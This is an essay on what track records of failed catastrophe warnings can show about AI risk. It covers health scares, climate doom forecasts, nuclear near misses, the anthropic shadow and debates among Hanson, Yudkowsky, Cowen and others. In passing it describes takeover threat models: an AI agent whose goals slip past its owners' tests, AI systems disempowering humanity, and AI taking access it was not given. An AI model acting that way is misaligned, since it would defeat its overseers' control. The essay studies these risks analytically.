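In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur started from a fairer sample, 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified as public controversies. Their subjects ranged from asbestos and thalidomide to oral contraceptives and the flavour enhancer MSG. Mazur chose old cases because scientists usually reach a consensus about an alleged hazard given enough time, and he used that consensus to decide which warnings had been true. He found that 18 (58%) were true and 13 false, as J. W. Anderson recounts in a review for the magazine Resources.

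He then looked for features that someone could have noticed at the time, and found that the best guide was the warning's source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. A forecaster who uses all 31 warnings as the reference class gets a base rate of 58%, but one who uses only the warnings from officials and advocates gets less than 50%, because the scientists' rate can't exceed 100%.

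Warnings were also less likely to be true if they appeared when the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were "no more or less likely to be valid" than those that got routine coverage. Mazur's cases therefore don't support Andreessen's use of the hysteria around AI as a reason for suspicion.

Mazur's guides fail on one of the most famous warnings of the period, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which turned the public against the insecticide DDT. Carson had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist and a citizen. Her book came out soon after the alarms over thalidomide and over weedkiller on cranberries, so her warning was hardly isolated. Both guides would have counted against her, yet Hansen and Tickner put DDT among the real risks.

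With only 31 cases, a few different verdicts would change the result, and researchers disagree about some of the cases. Hansen and colleagues searched Mazur's book, among other works, for alleged false alarms, and their table attributes seven to him. They concluded that none of the seven was a regulatory false positive, and they classified two, MSG and mercury in fish, as real risks. Mazur counts the cranberry scare as a false alarm, while they consider it undecided. His sample also leaves out warnings that never became public controversies, and nobody knows how often those were right.

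Still, his study comes closer than any of the lists to providing the likelihood ratio needed to weigh a mechanistic argument. He compared true and false warnings by their source. If he had also recorded whether each warning came with a convincing account of how the harm would happen, he would have had a rough likelihood ratio for mechanistic arguments about health.

### Predictions that civilisation will end

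Both studies are about harm to health and the environment, and a warning of that kind is much easier to fulfil than a prediction of doom. The warning about thalidomide was true because the drug harmed some of the people exposed to it. Global warming counts as a successful warning for Hansen and Tickner, who list it as a real risk, and as a failed one for Landau-Taylor, who lists it as an apocalypse that has not arrived. They are scoring predictions of different severity, since emissions can do serious damage without making the planet uninhabitable.

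Rode and Fischbeck's *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019) is the nearest thing to a systematic count of predictions this severe. They searched the internet for climate-related apocalyptic predictions by public figures and found 79, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from the researchers' university. The predicted time to catastrophe barely changed, averaging 22 years in forecasts from before 2000 and 21 years in later ones.

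A score of 0 out of 48 is very different from Mazur's 18 out of 31, but it is not as bad as 48 independent failures, because the same people appear in the list repeatedly. Ehrlich had been predicting environmental collapse since 1970, and Prince Charles repeated his warning with a new deadline after an earlier one passed. The 48 are also the forecasts most likely to be rash. Only 11 of the 79 forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the expired ones were made later and predicted disaster within about two decades. A more cautious forecast, made in 2005 about the year 2060, would be among the 31 whose dates had not yet come. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) also notes that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure".

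Their data also suggest why the failed forecasts that people remember are so embarrassing. Scientists mentioned some uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in less than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty were easier to find online. This is a selection effect, in which some cases are more likely than others to be seen or remembered. Someone who recalls past predictions from the news will recall too many confident ones from people with no scientific training. Rode and Fischbeck's own list may have the same bias, since they found its entries by searching online.

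No comparable dataset seems to exist for predicted technological catastrophes in general, although people worried about AI have asked for one. *Please, someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on an effective altruism forum, proposes spending up to $20,000 on researchers to build it. The post complains that sceptics group fears of AI with fears of bicycles and electricity. The dataset would therefore record whether the people who gave each warning were also building the technology, and whether their claims could have survived scrutiny at the time.

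Those two columns would separate cases that a simple list lumps together. In 2008 a man in Hawaii went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the possibility and found no cause for worry. Leo Szilard, by contrast, was a great nuclear physicist, and he made the public afraid of "cobalt bombs", weapons designed to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. Landau-Taylor considers his scenario unrealistic too, because weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee a sound warning, but a forecaster would want to know how often experts and outsiders had each been right before giving them the same base rate.

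A comment under the forum post gives "grey goo" as the closest parallel to AI that the commenter could think of. The term refers to tiny machines that would copy themselves out of control, which some technologists feared in the early 2000s. Around 2005, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology predicted that the underlying technology would arrive within ten years, and wanted a single international body to control it. The engineering proved far too difficult and nobody built the machines, so we never found out what they would do. The prediction about saccharin failed for a different reason, since people went on eating it and did not get the cancer that regulators had feared. A dataset would have to separate these two kinds of failure, because only a technology that people have built can add to the evidence about whether technologies are as dangerous as their critics fear.

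## What a record of failed predictions can show

Suppose such a dataset contained 20 independent warnings that a technology would bring down civilisation, all of them wrong. (The counts of warnings here and below are invented.) Dividing the number of correct warnings by the total can't give the right probability for the next one, because the result is zero whether 20 warnings have failed or only two.

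The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a remedy, the rule of succession. If s out of n past cases turned out a certain way, the probability that the next one will too is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

For 0 out of 20, this gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. The rule adds two imaginary cases to the record, one warning that came true and one that failed. It follows from a prior on which every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

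Statisticians can also work out how high the success rate might plausibly be. If 14% of such warnings came true, 20 in a row would fail only about 5% of the time, so 14% is the "95% upper bound". Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

When a record contains some successes, the choice between these mild priors matters little. If 5 of the 20 warnings had come true, the plain proportion would be 25%, Laplace's rule would give 27%, and another common prior, which adds half a case of each kind instead of a whole one, would give 26%. With no successes, the same three methods give 0%, 4.5% and 2.4%, and they differ only because of the imaginary cases added. A firmer prior matters even more. Someone who already thought that 1 warning in 100 comes true, as confidently as if they had watched 100 cases, would lower their estimate only to 1 in 120.

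Laplace applied his rule of succession to five thousand years of sunrises and calculated odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds should be far higher for anyone who understood what makes it rise, so he did not expect people who knew the mechanism to rely on the count.

### How many cases are independent?

Twenty failed warnings count as 20 separate pieces of evidence only if the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Landau-Taylor's list includes nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout and nuclear winter, but all three disasters require a large nuclear war, so the absence of such a war explains all three failed predictions. Similarly, the predictions of famine and exhausted resources were both based on the assumption that supply could not keep up with a growing population, so one mistake could explain both failures.

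If the 20 warnings are really 5 independent cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14%, and the upper bound rises to 45%.

The number of cases matters just as much for the outcome record. Suppose humanity has survived one dangerous episode, and that such episodes carry either a 1% or a 30% risk of catastrophe. The chance of survival was 99% if the risk was 1% and 70% if it was 30%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who had thought the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a 59% probability, a small rise from 50%. Surviving ten independent episodes would favour the lower risk by about 32 to 1 and raise that probability to 97%. But even ten would favour a 0.1% risk over a 1% risk by only 1.1 to 1.

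### Nuclear near misses

The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and compares each of its first 66 years to a coin toss, with heads meaning nuclear war. Every toss came up tails. From this record, Laplace's rule gives a 1.5% risk for the following year. The risk can hardly have been as high as 10% a year, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 66 years would then have been only about 1 in 1,000.

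The dispute over deterrence is mostly about smaller risks. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, thought the country would depend on deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara, one of his predecessors, thought this would "destroy nations". Sixty-six years without a nuclear war are only 1.8 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as they are if it is 1%. Yet over the 85-year life of a child born today, an annual risk of 0.1% means an 8% chance of nuclear war, and an annual risk of 1% means a 57% chance.

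Hellman looks at near misses as well as outcomes. He compares nuclear war with the crash of a Concorde in July 2000. Until then the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal accident, so by that measure it was the safest plane in the world. But its tyres failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash also began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank, so anyone who had studied the earlier failures could have seen the danger.

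It is much harder to tell how close the world has come to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the crew never came close to firing. President Kennedy put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even, whereas his national security adviser put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100.

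Baum and his co-authors collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but did not score how close each one came, because experts disagree. *Too Close for Comfort*, a report from the London think tank Chatham House, argues from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais has argued that no incident since 1945 came close. The absence of war still limits how dangerous the incidents can have been on average. If each of the 60 had carried an independent 10% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war would have been 0.2%. At 1% each, it would have been 55%.

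Near misses also allow a forecaster to divide the path to war into steps and use the record to estimate the steps that have happened. Baum and colleagues describe Hellman's early model of nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. From history, he estimated that there would be 0.06 triggering events a year and that a third of them would grow into such a crisis. Nobody has seen the remaining steps, so he guessed a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives an annual risk of between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from the guesses. The historical figures are uncertain too, since they rest on three triggering events.

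Hellman now favours a risk of about 1% a year. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it implies that civilisation could probably survive a thousand years of current policies. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he doubts that all of them would end peacefully. *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022), from a group of experienced forecasters, considers even 0.38% a year too high for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, partly because governments have learned from past close calls. Forecasters usually settle such differences by checking their estimates against many outcomes, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that there have been only a handful of crises in which anyone might plausibly have used nuclear weapons.

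### Disasters that people may have prevented

In a list he contributed to the forum post *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo counts the warnings about nuclear war and the hole in the ozone layer as true, and credits cooperation with averting both harms. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked, so that claim needs evidence that the harm was coming and that people did something capable of stopping it.

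There is good evidence that damage to the ozone layer had started before governments acted and that its cause shrank afterwards. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and measurements soon linked it to chlorine from these chemicals. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals, and the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere later peaked and began to fall. It is less clear that they averted the end of civilisation, because the main dangers of a thinner ozone layer were skin cancer, eye disease and crop damage, and manufacturers might have changed course later even without a treaty.

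The Y2K bug is a more doubtful case. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only scattered faults appeared on 1 January 2000. The errors were real, and one that was missed in Sheffield gave pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. But countries that had done much less to prepare, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems. They may have relied less on computers, or bought software that others had already repaired. The repairs surely prevented many failures, but given how those countries fared, it is hard to believe that the repairs prevented a general collapse.

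How to count a prevented disaster depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Suppose 4 of the 20 warnings described real dangers that people averted. A forecaster estimating the chance that a catastrophe will happen can count these four as failed predictions, provided people are as likely to respond to the next warning, and the estimate is still 1/22, or 4.5%. A forecaster estimating the chance of catastrophe if nobody responded should count them as successes, and Laplace's rule then gives 5/22, or 23%. Citing the 4.5% as a reason for doing nothing would therefore be a mistake.

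### Predictions that have not come due

If 8 of the 20 warnings gave no date, or one still in the future, only 12 have failed. Laplace's rule then gives 1/14, or 7%, and the upper bound is 22%.

A forecaster who never gives a date can never be wrong, which seems too lenient. One solution is to treat an undated warning as a claim about annual risk. McNamara did not say when nuclear weapons would destroy nations, but each year without a nuclear war counts slightly against the higher estimates of the risk, as in Hellman's coin tosses, so his warning can gradually lose credibility.

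Many predictions about advanced AI are still unresolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues on when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Neither sceptics nor forecasters can yet use those forecasts as evidence of a good or bad track record.

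### The anthropic shadow

A dataset of past warnings could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that failed predictions should not reassure us, because people who predict doom may, for all we know, be very good at it.

The post relies on an argument from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters. *Anthropic Shadow* considers a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and that humanity would have only a 10% chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets in this position, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also live on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past.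 Survivors who estimated the danger from the history of inhabited planets would put the chance of an eruption at 9% instead of 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the disaster, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however likely it was.

Ćirković and his colleagues used this to criticise a safety argument for particle colliders, the machines that the man in Hawaii sued to stop. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and his colleagues replied that this is not reassuring, because nobody could have observed the opposite.

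*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 safer planets each have a 1% chance. About 500 dangerous planets and 990 safer ones will have no eruption. If someone finds no eruption in their planet's past, the odds are therefore about 2 to 1 that it is one of the safer planets. An astronomer watching that planet from far away would get the same answer.

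The argument for an anthropic shadow takes survival as given. Among inhabited planets, 99.9% of the safer ones and 91% of the dangerous ones have had no eruption, so a clean record favours the safer type by only 1.1 to 1. But 991 safer planets have inhabitants and only 550 dangerous ones do, so being alive at all favours the safer type by another 1.8 to 1. Multiplying the ratios gives 2 to 1 again. Thomas thinks that people who believe in the shadow commit a form of base-rate neglect by leaving out the second ratio.

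The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point with an example of two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive, and then choose a gun for a second round. A plan to keep the same gun gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a plan to switch gives you about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because you have to use the dangerous gun once. Keeping the gun is better because surviving the first round is evidence that you picked the safer one.

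Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on contested choices. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the shadow can be real under the assumptions that a very large number of planets are inhabited and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. It objects that the second assumption is arbitrary, and hard even to define outside a simple model.

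The dispute matters little for most failed predictions of doom. The famines that Ehrlich predicted and the air war that Baldwin feared would have left many survivors to record them. *We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a post that defends the shadow, simulated disasters on 100,000 worlds and found a surprisingly small effect for any disaster short of extinction. When severe disasters could do lasting damage in the simulation, average observers still estimated the chance of the worst survivable ones at about half its true value. Correcting an error of that size would not make a long run of failed predictions a good record.

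### Which claims the record can test

The table shows how likely an unbroken run of failures would be if a given share of warnings came true.

| Share of warnings that come true | Chance that 20 independent warnings all fail | Chance that 5 all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 3% |
| 30% | 0.08% | 17% |
| 10% | 12% | 59% |
| 5% | 36% | 77% |
| 1% | 82% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 99.5% |

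Twenty independent failed warnings of catastrophe would all but refute the view that such warnings usually come true, and even five would count heavily against it. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects an AI catastrophe mainly because many clever people predict one. It also counts against confident predictions that civilisation will collapse by a particular year, since those are the predictions whose dates have passed without the collapse happening.

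The record is much less useful for choosing between small probabilities. Twenty failures favour a 1% success rate over a 5% one by only 2.3 to 1, and a 0.1% rate over a 1% one by 1.2 to 1. Carlsmith's original 5% estimate for a power-seeking catastrophe is close to the 4.5% that Laplace's rule gives after 20 failures. The 20 is invented, so the match is a coincidence, but it means a sceptic could not refute his estimate with a record of that length. For a disaster as bad as extinction, the difference between 5% and 0.1% could determine how much to spend on prevention.

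The record of failed predictions is least informative about what would happen if developers built AI systems that could disempower humanity and had a reason to try. Past warnings about famine or bombing did not involve such systems, and humanity has not yet encountered one. With no cases to count, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2, which is just its starting assumption.

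## How each side answers the other's evidence

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI is too new for past cases to be a guide. Unlike a typical sceptic, Hanson expected AI to transform the economy, and he relied on the record of past outcomes rather than on failed warnings. In his blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, he listed four times when something began to grow much faster than anything before it: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

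Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. Each kind of growth was about 60 to 270 times faster than the last. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson himself forecast a doubling time of a week to a month.

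Some people feared that a single AI "in some basement" could become powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. Hanson thought the historical record counted against this, because early adopters had gained less of an advantage with each economic transition. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. Information now spreads more easily and economies depend on each other more, so he expected the next transition to produce only moderate inequality. He also predicted that people would find excuses for treating AI as an exception, as they had with the dotcom economy.

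Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, in which Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. His companion asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Plato dismisses every such objection as special pleading, and the two have no way to settle which comparison is right. Yudkowsky argued that the outside view had a proven record on tasks like writing textbooks, where the same sorts of delay recur, but not on comparisons between things that work differently.

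Yudkowsky later specified when forecasters should rely on track records, in a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He argued that engineers who know exactly how each part behaves can calculate the path of a Moon rocket before anyone has launched one. If a task resembles many earlier ones, forecasters should use the results of those tasks. But if the underlying causes have changed, they can only reason about the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. His example was the steady growth of computing power, which depended partly on how fast human engineers think. He expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster took over the engineering, even if the past trend suggested otherwise.

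This is a good argument against extending a trend past a change in its causes, but it gives less support to any particular story about what happens next. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of a past case in which the two methods had clashed. Hanson was less attached to his trend than the dialogue implied, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. In *Parsing The Parable*, he wrote that inside and outside views are usually about equally valuable, and that uncertainty weakens both, since someone reasoning from causes has to choose a few factors out of many. Yudkowsky accepted that an inside view of something new is very uncertain, but he and Hanson still disagreed about whether the outside view is worth anything in such a case.

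### Reference class tennis

Two years later, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the outside view to end discussions. A commenter known as taw had classed belief in an AI "singularity" with beliefs that a new world is coming, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Hanson preferred the class of growth transitions. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life. He called this exchange "reference class tennis" and pointed out that nobody could lose. If one AI suddenly took off, people would say it had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had been like farming, and if nothing happened, they would say it had been like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

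Yudkowsky considers a reference class usable only if the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. A student's next homework assignment meets this test, but self-improving AI does not meet it for any of the three classes.

Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to cut discussion short, though he thought the 2008 post had. Hanson's *AI risk again* (2023) discusses the mechanism and lists what a sudden takeover would require. One venture would have to find an extremely potent innovation and keep it from its rivals, the resulting system would have to be an agent with its own plans, and its owners' tests would have to miss that its goals differ from theirs. Hanson agrees that this is logically possible but finds it "crazy far" from prior experience.

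Using the record to judge individual steps is more informative than using it to dismiss the whole story. But Hanson's best evidence is about one venture outgrowing the rest of the world. Carlsmith's argument allows for many AI systems, from many developers, together causing the damage, and the shrinking advantage of early adopters is much weaker evidence against that.

### Coffee and nuclear energy

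In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out why intelligent people kept telling him that past fears had come to nothing. His example was a social-media thread about how rulers once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. The thread implied that AI would turn out to be safe too.

Alexander considered several ways to make sense of the coffee story. It might show that alarm can be mistaken, but hardly anyone denies that. It might be meant as a reminder of the many other false alarms. But people have also taken many dangers too lightly, including tobacco and leaded petrol, so someone would have to show that false alarms are more common. Alexander thought nobody had done this and that it might be impossible. He was too pessimistic, at least about health scares, because Mazur's study had made such a count.

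Alexander then noticed that he had once enjoyed a similar argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Russell uses the story to argue that experts who call superintelligent AI impossible may be wrong too. But experts have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. The coffee and Rutherford examples refute only people who are completely certain, and few people on either side are.

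### What people mean by "outside view"

Some of the confusion arises because people use "outside view" to mean different things. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo listed the methods he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his outside-view and inside-view lists.

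Kokotajlo objected that other methods called "the outside view" are trusted because of reference class forecasting's good reputation. Kahneman's curriculum team could have learned from how long other teams took, but a person who finds AI risk weird and calls that feeling the outside view does not necessarily have the same kind of evidence. Kokotajlo thought most of the methods were sometimes useful but wanted people to name the one they were using.

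Under Kokotajlo's definitions, Hanson's growth forecast is trend extrapolation and the coffee story is an analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as like a reference class but with lower standards. Mazur's 31 warnings come much closer to a real reference class. Kokotajlo had also heard people worried about AI say "inside view" when they meant they were deferring to a few people they trusted.

### Cowen's agnosticism

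Tyler Cowen, an economist at the same university as Hanson, argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody is good at predicting the longer-term effects of a radical technology, and he offers no base rate. No one at the start of printing foresaw the scientific revolution or the role of books in the wars of religion. He concludes that every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including extinction, and therefore recommends "radical agnosticism". He also advises against debating the worriers on their own terms. Destruction is easy to describe, he says, while it is hard to see how a complicated society would hold together, so people who reason about the future from scratch get more pessimistic the longer they go on.

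In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander argued that having no idea what will happen is no reason to conclude that it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship heading for Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might be long dead. Someone could list a hundred possibilities and include only one in which the aliens kill everyone, but that would not make the chance 1%. The possibilities are not equally likely, and anyone can lengthen the list by dividing up the harmless ones. Alexander put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 33% and asked Cowen for his estimate.

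A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the* objected more narrowly that engineers can tell a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society over a century. Cowen's examples all concern a technology's long-run effects, whereas many claims about AI concern what a particular kind of system will do when somebody switches it on.

Cowen is also less agnostic about the benefits. In the same post, he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which he could not know if the future were as hard to predict as he says. By June 2026, in a keynote described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he was predicting that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, without mass unemployment. This is not a flat contradiction, because he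 had always allowed that people can make short-term forecasts, but a forecast of 2.5% growth rules out many futures, including Hanson's.

Alexander's reply doesn't refute all of Cowen's case. Cowen also argued that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, that countries can't reach an agreement to stop AI development, and that AI might help with other dangers. If the world would be unsafe without AI too, that could justify going ahead even if AI were quite dangerous. But this argument requires comparing the risk with AI to the risk without it, and Cowen estimates neither.

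### Neither a reference class nor a theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think neither side can justify a probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic with similar past cases, a good theory or personal judgement. They argue that no past case is similar enough, and that there is no theory of technological progress and government to support an estimate, as theory partly does for asteroid strikes. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements of well-informed forecasters differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI based on these estimates, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept.

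They also don't think a forecaster's past success makes the estimates reliable. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher. They conclude that if forecasters exaggerate tiny risks, nobody can detect it.

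That conclusion depends on the set-up. The two forecasters agree about every event with a probability above 1%, so 99% of the questions don't help tell them apart. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities between 0% and 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough to distinguish them. The cautious forecaster would expect ten of those events to happen, and only about five would. A test like this can show whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to AI.

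They also make claims that their own standards seem to rule out. They write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), but this prediction also lacks a reference class or a tested theory. A reader commenting on the essay made the same complaint, asking whether the uncertainty applies to both sides. When an American official called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. That puts their limit near 0.015%, and drawing such a fine distinction seems inconsistent with their view that such numbers are meaningless for policy.

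Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But a government that rejects every measure that would be wasteful at negligible risk will act much as if it knew the risk was negligible. So governments following this advice still need a probability, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that anyone who offers one to a government should show how they got it.

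### Answering different questions

Many of these replies don't address the other side's argument because the two people are answering different questions. Alexander wanted to know how likely a catastrophe is, and Cowen mostly wanted to know whether to go ahead. Taw was judging a belief by the other beliefs it resembled, while Yudkowsky was thinking about what a self-improving program could do.

Two people who answer different questions may not contradict each other, but that is no reason to ignore either of them, since the answer to one question often affects the answer to the other. Hanson and Yudkowsky eventually both considered how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They never agreed, but growth statistics and arguments about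 self-improvement could now count for or against the same claim.

### Screening off

Each side also tends to think that its own evidence makes the other's redundant. That can be true. If the tenant with the unreliable smoke alarm opens the kitchen door and sees flames, the 19 false alarms no longer matter. Statisticians say that the details of the case have screened off the base rate, meaning that the base rate adds no further information. The smell of burning plastic did not screen it off, so the false alarms still mattered at that point.

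Past warnings about other technologies are relevant to AI because they are evidence of how often clever people are convinced by mistaken arguments for catastrophe. People who worry about AI often dismiss these warnings because they weren't about AI. Knowing a lot about AI justifies setting that evidence aside only if the knowledge is enough to rule out a mistake. An engineer who has tested every part of a rocket is close to having that kind of knowledge. The evidence for AI risk is suggestive but less conclusive, because several steps in the argument rest on judgement.

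Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat the track record as a reason not to read the argument. Even if Landau-Taylor is right that false warnings usually came with plausible reasoning, such reasoning is still some evidence for a warning if true warnings came with it more often.

A worried researcher who took the track record seriously would re-examine the predictions of famine in the 1970s and show which step in that argument fails a test that the case for AI risk passes. To take the mechanistic argument seriously, a sceptic would name a kind of finding that rarely supported false warnings, such as AI systems repeatedly taking access they weren't given, and agree to raise their estimate of the risk if it appeared.

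### Choosing the reference class

Alexander's reply to Cowen shows how much a base rate depends on the choice of reference class. Humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, and none of them killed everyone. But a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and each time, he says, the new species wiped out its predecessor. Laplace's rule gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species.

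Neither reference class is a good guide to AI risk. Most of the inventions could never have killed everyone. No early human species designed its successor or could switch it off, and researchers still argue about why several of them died out. Alexander offered the 93% figure to show that anyone who starts from the inventions has to explain that choice. He did not mean it as an estimate.

Some ways of choosing a reference class are worse than others, though nobody has a rule that picks the right one. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky objected to people who form a question, perhaps with an answer already in mind, and only then decide which past cases are relevant. With a real outside view, he wrote, you can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson proposed taking the categories from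 research on economic growth, where economists have already worked out what speeds growth up or slows it down. This would stop people from inventing a class to suit their conclusion, but it would not address Yudkowsky's worry that the research describes economies run by humans.

Even a close reference class can produce a wrong forecast. Software companies usually grow very fast for a year or two and then slow down. But according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 forum post, OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing by more than 100% a year when they already had billions of dollars in revenue, and Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter.

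The lack of a rule for choosing a reference class is a good reason not to let any single class decide the matter, even one's own favourite, but it doesn't justify ignoring them all. A forecaster could choose several classes before looking up the results, report the answer from each, and explain what AI has in common with the cases in it. When the answers range from 1% to 93%, the reader at least learns that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of class, so the forecaster's main task is to defend that choice.

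### Arguing from single examples

Opponents have good reason to ignore a single false alarm if it was chosen because it was false. Suppose you are unsure whether 50% or 90% of alarms about technology are false. If an alarm drawn at random turns out to be false, that favours the higher figure by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If someone searched for a false alarm and found the one about coffee, that favours neither figure, because the search would have succeeded either way. The same applies if someone searched for a mistaken dismissal and found Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy.

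The proper response to a single example, such as coffee, is to ask for the rest of the cases. Mazur's sample and Rode and Fischbeck's list each cover multiple cases, so they deserve an answer in a way that the coffee example does not.

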